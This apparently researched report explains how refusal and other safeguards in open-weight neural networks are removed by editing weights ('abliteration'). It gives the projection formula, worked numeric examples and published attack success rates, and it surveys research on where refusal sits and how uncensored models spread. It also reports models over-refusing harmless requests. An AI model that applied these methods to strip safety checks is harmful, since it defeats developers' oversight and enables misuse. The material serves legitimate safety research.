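# Removing built-in checks from trained neural networks by editing their weights, and the defences against it

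## What is a check inside a trained network, and who would remove it?

In this report, a check is a behaviour that developers have trained or built into a neural network's weights, and that restricts the network's use or verifies something about it. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, an image classifier may work properly only for paying customers, and a speech model may react to one secret recording in a way that lets its owner recognise a stolen copy.

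Anyone who has the weights can try to find the ones that carry out the check and change them. This has become common with language models, where it is popularly called abliteration. By July 2026, thousands of altered models were free to download.

### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, in stages called layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input list x by a grid of numbers W, adds a fixed list b, and applies a simple function f to each entry of the result, often one that replaces negative values with zero:

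y = f(Wx + b)

The entries of W and b are the network's weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of examples, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The lists that pass from layer to layer are the activations, which differ for every input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that because the weights hold what a model has learned, a person who has them can reuse or adapt the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change.

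Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each. Every layer reads that list, computes a correction and adds it on:

h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

Here F also uses the lists for earlier tokens. The running list h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more grid of weights turns h into a score for every possible next token. Layers affect one another only by adding to the stream and reading from it, so if an early layer detects that a request is about explosives, it must add that information to the stream before a later layer can use it.

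A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow r of length one, and the component of h along r is the number r·h, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, if d = 2 and r = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along r, and the activation (0, 5) has a component of 4. The component depends on both entries of the activation, so it can't be determined from either one alone.

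The claim that a network contains a direction for some property, such as "this text is in French", can mean two things about r·h. The weak version is that r·h is reliably higher when the property is present. The strong version is that raising or lowering r·h, with everything else left alone, changes the output as if the property had changed. A direction can meet the weak version without meeting the strong one, and only a direction that meets the strong one is useful for switching a behaviour off. Refusal in language models has such a direction, the one along which refused and answered requests differ most on average.

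### Refusals, locks and watermarks

Refusal is the check most people have encountered. After its main training, a language model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further, partly on examples in which a harmful request is politely refused. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in August 2026, scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, according to *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026).

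An authorization lock makes a network accurate only for users who hold a key. Suppose a firm sells a device containing a classifier for medical scans. It can train the classifier to label a scan correctly when the image carries a faint pattern that licensed devices add, and to answer roughly at random when the pattern is missing. Someone who copies the classifier's file off the device gets a classifier that does not work.

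An ownership watermark helps a firm detect copying of its model but doesn't restrict the model's use. The same firm might train its classifier to give absurd, prearranged labels to fifty secret images. If a rival's product gives those images the same labels, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the firm has evidence that the rival copied its model.

All of these checks sit in the same weights that do the network's ordinary work. A filter, by contrast, is a separate program that reads what goes into a model or what comes out, and blocks some of it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Anthropic, which screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Downloaded models have no such screen, and nobody can revoke access to them. A developer could publish a filter with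 the weights, but the person running the model can leave it out. Developers who release their models rely heavily on checks inside the weights because these at least come with the downloaded file.

### What the holder of the weights can do

Throughout this report, the person removing the check has white-box access to the network, meaning that they can read and change its weights and internal activations. They may have downloaded, licensed or stolen the network. They want to remove the check and keep everything else intact.

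Removing a check is useful only if the rest of the model keeps working. Setting every weight to zero would stop a model from refusing, but it would also stop it from doing anything useful. Any claim of success therefore needs two measurements, one of whether the check is gone and one of how well the edited model does on ordinary tasks. For refusal, the first is either the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, as scored by a stated judge, or the residual refusal, which is the share it still declines. These need not add up to 100%, since a damaged model may neither refuse nor say anything useful. For a lock, the first measurement is accuracy without the key, and for a watermark, it is whether the owner's test still comes out positive.

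Holders of the weights usually lack the original training data, the computing budget used to train the model and the key or secret images, if there are any. But they have time to try one change after another in private, measure each and keep the best. The developer has to settle on a defence before release because, as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights once they are public.

A network in this position is open to several quite different attacks, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

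A weight edit changes chosen weights directly, without further training on examples. Whoever holds the network decides what to change by examining its weights and activations. One example is directional ablation, which removes the component of the activations or the weights along one direction. When that direction is the one for refusal, people call it abliteration.

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new examples, which adjusts its weights in many small steps. If the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the training can undo the model's refusal. Whoever does this has to supply the examples and pay for the computing, but doesn't need to know where in the network the check sits. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update on technical safeguards, noted that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful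 tasks or to disable safeguards, and it judged the available countermeasures immature.

Function-preserving rewiring changes a network's weights or structure without changing its outputs. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with the weights into and out of each, leaves the output the same for every input. So does doubling everything that feeds into a unit and halving what comes out, if the unit replaces negative values with zero, because max(0, 2a)/2 = max(0, a). Rewiring of this kind can't stop a model from refusing, because a refusal is an output. But it can ruin a watermark that the owner reads from particular positions in the weights, and a developer could in principle rewire a network before release to make it harder to edit.

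### Why people do it

Most of the public alarm is about misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques, including abliteration, got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Wright reports that Anthropic's edited copy scored 3%, 2% and 12% on the three refusal tests where the released model had scored about 90%. The Anthropic team concluded that weak safeguards on such a capable model significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders benefit from the same abilities. Anthropic also competes with open-weight models, and Wright argues that fears about them have at least as much to do with commercial rivalry inside the United States as with safety. That is a reason to read the policy conclusions with some care, though it does not cast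 doubt on the test scores.

Security testers have a use for edited models because their work looks like an attack. A start-up in Palo Alto sells a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, for what it describes as offensive cyber work, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. According to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson said that the firm's models still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The firm seems to be courting customers whom other models have annoyed. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many users complained that it refused harmless questions because they touched on biology or cybersecurity. Wright calls removing safeguards altogether a reckless answer to that complaint, and notes that no US federal policy requires developers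 to build in particular safeguards.

Others object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, calls the safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) that removal only "turns a model into an answering machine".

Researchers also disable refusal to learn how safety training works or how easily it can be undone. Anthropic did this in its test of GLM-5.3. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) measured the removal of refusal on ten open-weight models. Its author released edited versions of one model, which anyone can download after filling in a form that records who they are, but withheld the edited versions of Google's Gemma because Gemma's terms of use forbid attempts to get round safety filters.

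Theft is a motive mainly for removing locks and watermarks. A thief who has copied a commercial model wants to run it without the key and to keep the owner from proving where it came from. These checks protect the developer's income rather than the public, and the thief, if anything, cares more than other attackers about keeping the model's full accuracy.

How much each motive contributes is hard to say. Weidmann claims that most of the demand for models without refusals comes from legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The best available figures come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), which found 1,643 public software projects built on such models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The firm classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were made for hacking,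 fraud or malware, or for content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of all the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. These figures count projects, not users or harm done, and criminals have good reason not to publish their code. Still, the figures suggest that it isn't safe to describe the use of these models as either mostly research or mostly crime.

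Experts disagree about whether the benefits of models without safeguards outweigh the risks. The ethicist Catherine Flick thinks they do not. Andrew Arditi, whose work in 2024 laid the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker "I honestly feel a bit torn", and would like a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with nearly every restriction removed.

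### How common edited models are, and what their host does about them

Most open-weight models are distributed through the website Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In an earlier and more careful count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed safety behaviour, by weight edits or fine-tuning. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. These totals are approximate because a language model classified the models and no human checked a sample.

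Before November 2025, people uploaded about 89 new originals a month. Then a tool appeared that reduced the job to a single command, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The tool accounted for a little over half of these, which leaves roughly 150 a month from other methods, still well above the old rate. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were produced. People now routinely modify popular models this way. Versions without refusals were already public for nine of the ten models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. However, models labelled "uncensored" don't comply with every unsafe request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

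Hugging Face has no rule specifically against removing a model's refusals. Its content policy, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbids content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, and content for gaining unauthorized access to systems or devices. The policy also requires uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk that their material could help produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror content. Penalties range from removal of the content to closure of the account. An edited model that answers everything will write malware on request, but it wasn't necessarily designed for that, and Stokel-Walker finds it hard to tell where the company draws the line. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive cyber use, but left up other edited models from the same uploader, including another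 GLM-5.3. The company did not answer questions about the difference.

Licences do little to stop people from publishing edited copies of a model. One careful researcher withheld edited copies of Gemma because of its licence terms, but other people's edited copies were already online.

Taking down an original model leaves its repackaged copies in place, and each original has on average 2.4 of them, under other accounts and in other formats. More than a thousand accounts produce edited models, most of them only once, but 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Action against those three would therefore reach much further than action against the producers. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face after publishing 936 copies, but the firm says those copies still circulate elsewhere. The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward acknowledged to Stokel-Walker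 that determined criminals could remove a model's checks themselves, but he saw that as different from handing the finished product to everyone.

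## Where in a language model does refusal sit?

To switch off refusal without retraining, someone with a model's weights has to find what refusal depends on inside the network. Researchers have looked at single weights, larger components and directions in the residual stream. Directions have been the easiest to find, though researchers still disagree about how many of them refusal depends on.

### Estimating a direction from two averages

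The usual method needs only two averages. Researchers run a model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones. Each time, they record the residual stream at the same layer and token position, normally just after the end of the request, where the model is about to start its reply. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the estimate is

r = μ − ν

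scaled to length one. For example, if μ = (4, 7) and ν = (1, 3), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Whatever varies from request to request within a group tends to average out, and what differs between the groups remains.

r reflects every systematic difference between the harmful and harmless requests. If the harmful ones are mostly about weapons and hacking while the harmless ones are about grammar and holidays, r will partly reflect topic. The activations may also carry information that no later layer uses. So r may predict refusal without controlling it.

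To find out, researchers change the component and watch the output. They can add the difference between the averages to the activations for a harmless request, or remove the component along r from the activations for a harmful one:

h_new = h − (r·h)r

If the direction r is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along r, and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r. A direction is enough to cause refusal if adding it makes a model refuse requests it would normally answer, and refusal depends on the direction if removing it stops the model from refusing.

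The choice of requests can decide whether the method works. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment by Petrov (2026) in which harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones produced no direction that controlled refusal. Matching the topics may have cancelled the refusal signal too, or the usual direction may work partly because it captures topic. Researchers can also sort requests by whether the model refuses them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) averages over refused and non-refused requests, then checks the resulting direction by adding and removing it. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so sorting by harmfulness and sorting by refusal usually produce similar groups. This makes it hard to tell whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

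### The 2024 study of 13 chat models

The standard evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activations on 128 harmless requests from the mean activations on 128 harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for every layer and every token position between the request and the reply.

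They chose among the candidates using 32 further requests of each kind. The chosen direction had to suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added, while barely changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output may simply represent the word "I", with which many refusals begin, and removing it would block the word without affecting whatever led to the refusal. The chosen directions came from between 26% and 78% of the way through the network.

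The appendices to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* give a score for both tests, based on the probability that the reply opens with one of the model's typical refusal words. With the direction removed, the average score on harmful requests corresponded to odds of at least 70 to 1 against a refusal opening in every model. With the direction added, the average score on harmless requests corresponded to odds of about 3 to 1 or more in favour in 12 of the models, but to roughly even odds in Llama-3 70B. These figures somewhat overstate the effects, because the researchers picked the directions using the same requests.

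The researchers then had the models write full replies to new requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. On 100 harmless requests, adding the direction made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

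Arditi and colleagues scored each reply by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and, separately, by having another model classify the text as safe or unsafe. Either score alone can mislead. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal but then outlined how to break into a laboratory.

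To compare the method with other attacks, the team edited the weights to remove the direction permanently, which has the same effect as removing it while the model runs. They tested six models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and used its classifier to judge the answers. The table shows attack success rates in percent. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.

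| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama-2 system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, and the researchers suggest that the edited model follows it like any other instruction. However, the same prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models, lowering the 7B model's score only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Over 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, against 76.7% and 5.9 points for the edited Qwen 7B. So removing the direction disables most of what makes these models refuse by default. At least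 in Llama-2, a written instruction can restore much of the refusal, but anyone who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out.

The results are strong evidence that such a direction exists and matters in these 13 models. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction, and warn that the findings may not hold for larger or later models.

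### Weights, attention heads and experts

A direction describes a signal in the residual stream, but some of the network's weights must produce that signal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for them in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2. One of their methods gives each single weight w an importance score:

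importance = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Here L is large when the model assigns a low probability to an example reply, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as w changes. Multiplying that rate by w estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. The researchers calculated the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers.

Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores destroyed refusal in the 7B model, but it also cut average accuracy on six ordinary tests from 58% to about 35%, since a model needs general language ability to refuse properly. The researchers then deleted only weights that scored high for refusal and not for ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate close to 100% and kept accuracy above 50%. The success measure was lenient because it counted any reply without the usual refusal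 phrases.

The same study found a similar result for ranks. Any grid of weights equals a sum of simple grids, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The rank is the smallest number of simple grids needed. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. One such edit raised attack success in ordinary use to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons", so their 3% is a share of the model's weights. The word usually means a unit in a layer, with many weights leading into it. They found that the weights important for refusal overlapped less with those important for ordinary answers in the feed-forward parts of the network, where such units sit, than in the attention parts. Both models come from one family, so the percentages may not hold for others. Protecting the critical weights may not be enough to preserve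 refusals. When the researchers froze nearly half of the model's weights, chosen for their importance to refusal, further training on 100 ordinary examples still broke the refusals.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. Each head determines which earlier tokens to copy from and what to copy. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the text of the harmful request. When the researchers appended a string of characters designed to make the model comply, the heads drew on that string instead, and their contribution to the direction fell sharply. This suggests that the heads carry information about harmfulness from the request to the point where the reply begins, though the test covered only one model and one string.

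Other researchers have removed attention heads to find which ones refusal depends on. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced a score for each head. *SafeSeek* (2026) restates this score as the average drop in the probability of refusing harmful requests when that head is removed, with any increase counted as zero. A second procedure builds a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that raises the combined score most. Removing the selected heads made Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, a related model, answer significantly more harmful requests, with little loss of helpfulness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead ranked heads by how strongly they write along the refusal direction, and also found that removing a few could bypass refusal.

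Removing attention heads has not always disabled refusal. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), removing up to 20 supposed safety heads undid at most one refusal per model, out of 39 to 50, in versions of Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma. The paper selected heads by how strongly they attended to a safety instruction, which may be a poor guide to what they contribute. In earlier work, Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 1,024 heads. More than half of the classifiers could tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy, but removing the heads with the best classifiers disabled refusal less effectively than removing selected weights. Information about harm seems to be available almost everywhere in the network, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head.

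Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts structure, which gives researchers one more place to look for refusal. Each feed-forward part consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied three such models in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Subtracting a refusal direction from the whole residual stream gave attack success rates of 65% to 95%, as judged by GPT-4o, so the ordinary method still worked on these models.

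They then estimated directions from the outputs of individual experts. Subtracting a single expert's direction achieved on average 78% of the original effect at the layer and position where it worked best, but 54% where whole-stream subtraction had worked best. This doesn't prove that one expert produces most of the refusal signal, because an expert's input already contains what earlier layers have written, and its output may just pass that on.

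Earlier work identified "safety experts" differently, by looking for those that the router picks more often for harmful requests. Forcing or blocking these experts produced attack success rates of only about 20% to 40%. Marbut and colleagues found that the router's choices did not reliably indicate which experts gave effective directions.

### Why removing a part can understate its role

Removing parts one at a time can also understate a part's contribution, because later parts of the network may compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose an early head adds 4 to the component along the refusal direction, and a later head adds 3 only if the component is still close to zero. Removing the early head lowers the total from 4 to 3, so its measured contribution would be 1, even though it normally supplies all 4.

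*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* credits McGrath and colleagues (2023) with finding self-repair and lists it among the reasons a newer model might keep refusing after an edit, but does not measure it. There is some evidence of self-repair in refusal. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed.

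Directional ablation at every layer counters the simplest form of self-repair, because if a later layer writes the refusal direction again, the next removal erases it. But ablation can't stop a later layer from producing a refusal through some other direction.

In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, refusal depends partly on the text the model has just written, which gives these models another way to recover refusal when their activations are changed. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that changing the activations affects refusal less when the original reasoning is kept than when the model can write new reasoning under the changed activations. Giving this new reasoning to a model with unchanged activations also influenced whether it complied. Refusal depends on the activations too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found attention heads in reasoning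 models that work against refusal, and removing 3% of the identified heads brought the probability of harmful output below 10%. It lists self-repair as a limitation of removing heads.

### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. They searched for refusal directions by adjusting a random direction step by step, rather than by comparing averages. Adding the resulting direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones.

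They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take N directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another. The sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative, and not all are zero, form a cone. In two dimensions, for example, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) and everything else in that quarter of the plane. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. In the Qwen family, the weakest directions worked less and less well as the number of dimensions grew, and larger models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

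A cone of working directions doesn't by itself imply several mechanisms. If directions r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation h leaves r·h unchanged at that layer. But the next layer computes its contribution from the altered activation, which can change r·h. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

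They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's alignment with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it. Each bypassed refusal much better than a random direction, although those found later in the search were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the ordinary direction. Removing several ordinary directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

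This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence about what the model normally uses. The search optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which the researchers had produced with the ordinary refusal direction, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They did show that text in the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions, and that this text bypassed refusal 36% of the time. However, they had designed the text specifically to suppress that direction.

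Joad and colleagues compared different reasons for refusing. They built 11 sets of requests, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions, requests that assume the model has a body, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each set gave its own direction in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and a few pairs were close to 0.

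Nevertheless, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until they refused nearly everything. The style of the refusals differed. One direction produced replies stressing that the model isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral or legal objections.

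Removal gave a different picture. The researchers measured how many refusals disappeared from a common pool of requests when they removed one direction, and compared this with a direction averaged over a mixture of all 11 sets:

| Model | Best of the 11 separate directions | Worst of the 11 | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 0.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.1% | 14.1% | 69.5% |
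| Gemma-2-9B | 14.1% | 0.0% | 81.1% |

Part of the reason may be geometric. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one shortens an activation that lies along the other by only 13%, whereas adding either one raises the component along both. But the results also depend on which requests the researchers test. In another of their tests, removing a direction taken from safety refusals made those refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of the refusals in the non-safety categories.

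Joad and colleagues explain the pattern by a few features that are active across many kinds of refusal. They found these with sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break an activation into a limited number of more interpretable features. A longer list of features appeared only with particular subjects or styles. On this view, the 11 directions are different mixtures that all contain some of the shared features, which is why each can cause refusal and why the mixed direction removes so much of it.

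Results from other groups are mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that one dimension was enough to steer refusals of unsafe requests, and Pan and colleagues (2025), who found one dominant direction in Llama-3-8B and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, that modified its effect. However, Piras and colleagues (2026) reported that removing several directions worked better than removing one. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Several mechanisms may feed a signal that one direction captures well enough for practical purposes, and even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove them all.

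More experiments that only add directions are unlikely to resolve the dispute, because adding any of the candidates makes the model refuse. It would be more useful to remove directions and test which refusals remain. If refusal has just one direction, removing it should stop every other candidate from causing refusal, for all kinds of request. If there are independent mechanisms, some refusals should survive until all of the directions are removed, and different directions should matter for different requests. If there is a shared core, subtracting it from each of the 11 directions should stop them from causing refusal, though they might still influence style. A fair comparison should also allow each method the same amount of searching and the same damage to ordinary answers, since removing more directions takes more out of the model. At present, the evidence supports treating the single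 direction as an effective control in many models, but not as a complete description of how they refuse.

### Recognising harm and refusing are different things

A model could in principle register that a request is harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token before the reply, at the end of the fixed markers that chat software adds to every request.

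Researchers studied cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because harmfulness and refusal coincide in all other cases. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer looked like an ordinary harmless one. Removing the fixed markers between the request and the reply made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that in some cases refusal forms at those markers.

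The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made models refuse them, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

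Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction makes the model refuse without changing its assessment of the request. A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong questioned this, pointing out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. A direction that merely makes negative words more likely would also produce "No", whatever the model's assessment. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. Their result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, since that direction made the model answer "Certainly", the opposite of what making refusal words more likely would produce.

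The distinction may explain why some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) work. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it studied, and *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both. The results probably depend on the jailbreak and on where in the prompt researchers measure the signals.

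Because of this separation, editing the weights to remove refusal need not remove the model's ability to recognise a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal was robust even to fine-tuning a model to accept such requests. They also used the signal to detect harmful requests. When the requests were disguised with persuasive language, a detector built from Qwen2's activations was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model made to detect unsafe content.

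## How does a weight edit switch refusal off, and how reliably?

Removing a direction from the activations requires running extra code every time someone uses the model. Anyone who has the weights can instead edit them once so that the network no longer writes anything along that direction. The result is an ordinary model file that people can copy, compress and share.

### The projection

Suppose a part of the network multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W and adds the result to the residual stream. For a direction r of length one, the edit replaces W with

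W' = W − r rᵀ W

Here rᵀ is r written as a row. Multiplying each row of W by the matching entry of r and adding the results gives the row rᵀW. Multiplying that row by each entry of r gives the rows of r rᵀ W, a matrix the same size as W that contains the part of W whose output lies along r.

The component of the new output along r is

r·(W'x) = rᵀWx − (rᵀr)(rᵀWx) = 0

because rᵀr is the squared length of r, which is 1. This is true for every x, so no request can make the edited grid write along r.

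For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Then rᵀW is 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 1) = (2, 0.8), and r rᵀ W has the rows (1.2, 0.48) and (1.6, 0.64). Subtracting these from W leaves the rows (0.8, −0.48) and (−0.6, 0.36). Before the edit, the input (1, 0) gave (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along r. After it, the same input gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

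The input (0, 1) now gives (−0.48, 0.36), which lies on the same line through the origin as (0.8, −0.6). Removing one direction from a two-dimensional space leaves only one dimension, so every output now lies on that line. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the same edit leaves 4,095.

The residual stream is the sum of what the network writes to it, so the edit has to cover every grid of weights that writes there, including the one that produces the starting activations, and any constants added along the way. The stream's component along r is then zero at every layer for every request, so it can no longer influence which requests the model refuses. An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* proves that the edit is equivalent to removing this component from the activations at every layer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses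 the two methods interchangeably but points out that they correspond to different threats, since changing the activations requires control of the running program, while editing the weights changes the model permanently.

The equivalence can fail in models that rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream, as recent Gemma and OLMo models do. For example, if the model doubles the second entry, the output (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r, so part of the removed direction has come back. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young corrected one kind of edit for the rescaling on four such models, and the share of harmful requests they refused fell by a further 3 to 20 percentage points.

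### Why the edit needs no training

Unlike fine-tuning, the projection needs no examples of harmful answers and no gradual adjustment of the weights. Whoever makes the edit runs the model on some requests to estimate r, then subtracts the rank-one grid r rᵀ W from each grid W.

Setting the component along r to zero can change the activations for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In the earlier example of how to estimate a direction, the average activation was (4, 7) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones, so their components along r = (0.6, 0.8) are 8 and 3. The edit changes both to 0, rather than changing the harmful value to the harmless one, and may produce activations that never came up in training. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) warn in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that the activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful after the removal. They found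 that one model, from the RWKV family, produced nonsense. One refinement first removes from r its component along the average harmless activation, so the edit leaves that average unchanged.

### Several directions, or none

If refusal depends on more than one direction, as some researchers argue, an edit can remove several. For directions r₁ to r_k at right angles to one another, the formula becomes

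W' = W − (r₁r₁ᵀ + … + r_k r_kᵀ) W

Overlapping directions must first be replaced with perpendicular ones that span the same space, or the edit would subtract the shared part twice. Each extra direction the edit removes is one the model can no longer write along, whether or not refusal depended on it.

Other edits use optimisation to find a change to W without estimating a direction. They search for a change that makes the layer's outputs for harmful requests resemble its outputs for harmless ones, while keeping its outputs for harmless requests the same. In principle, this can remove any refusal mechanism that passes through the edited layers, including one that doesn't lie along a few fixed directions. However, the change may fit the particular requests used in the search and work less well on others.

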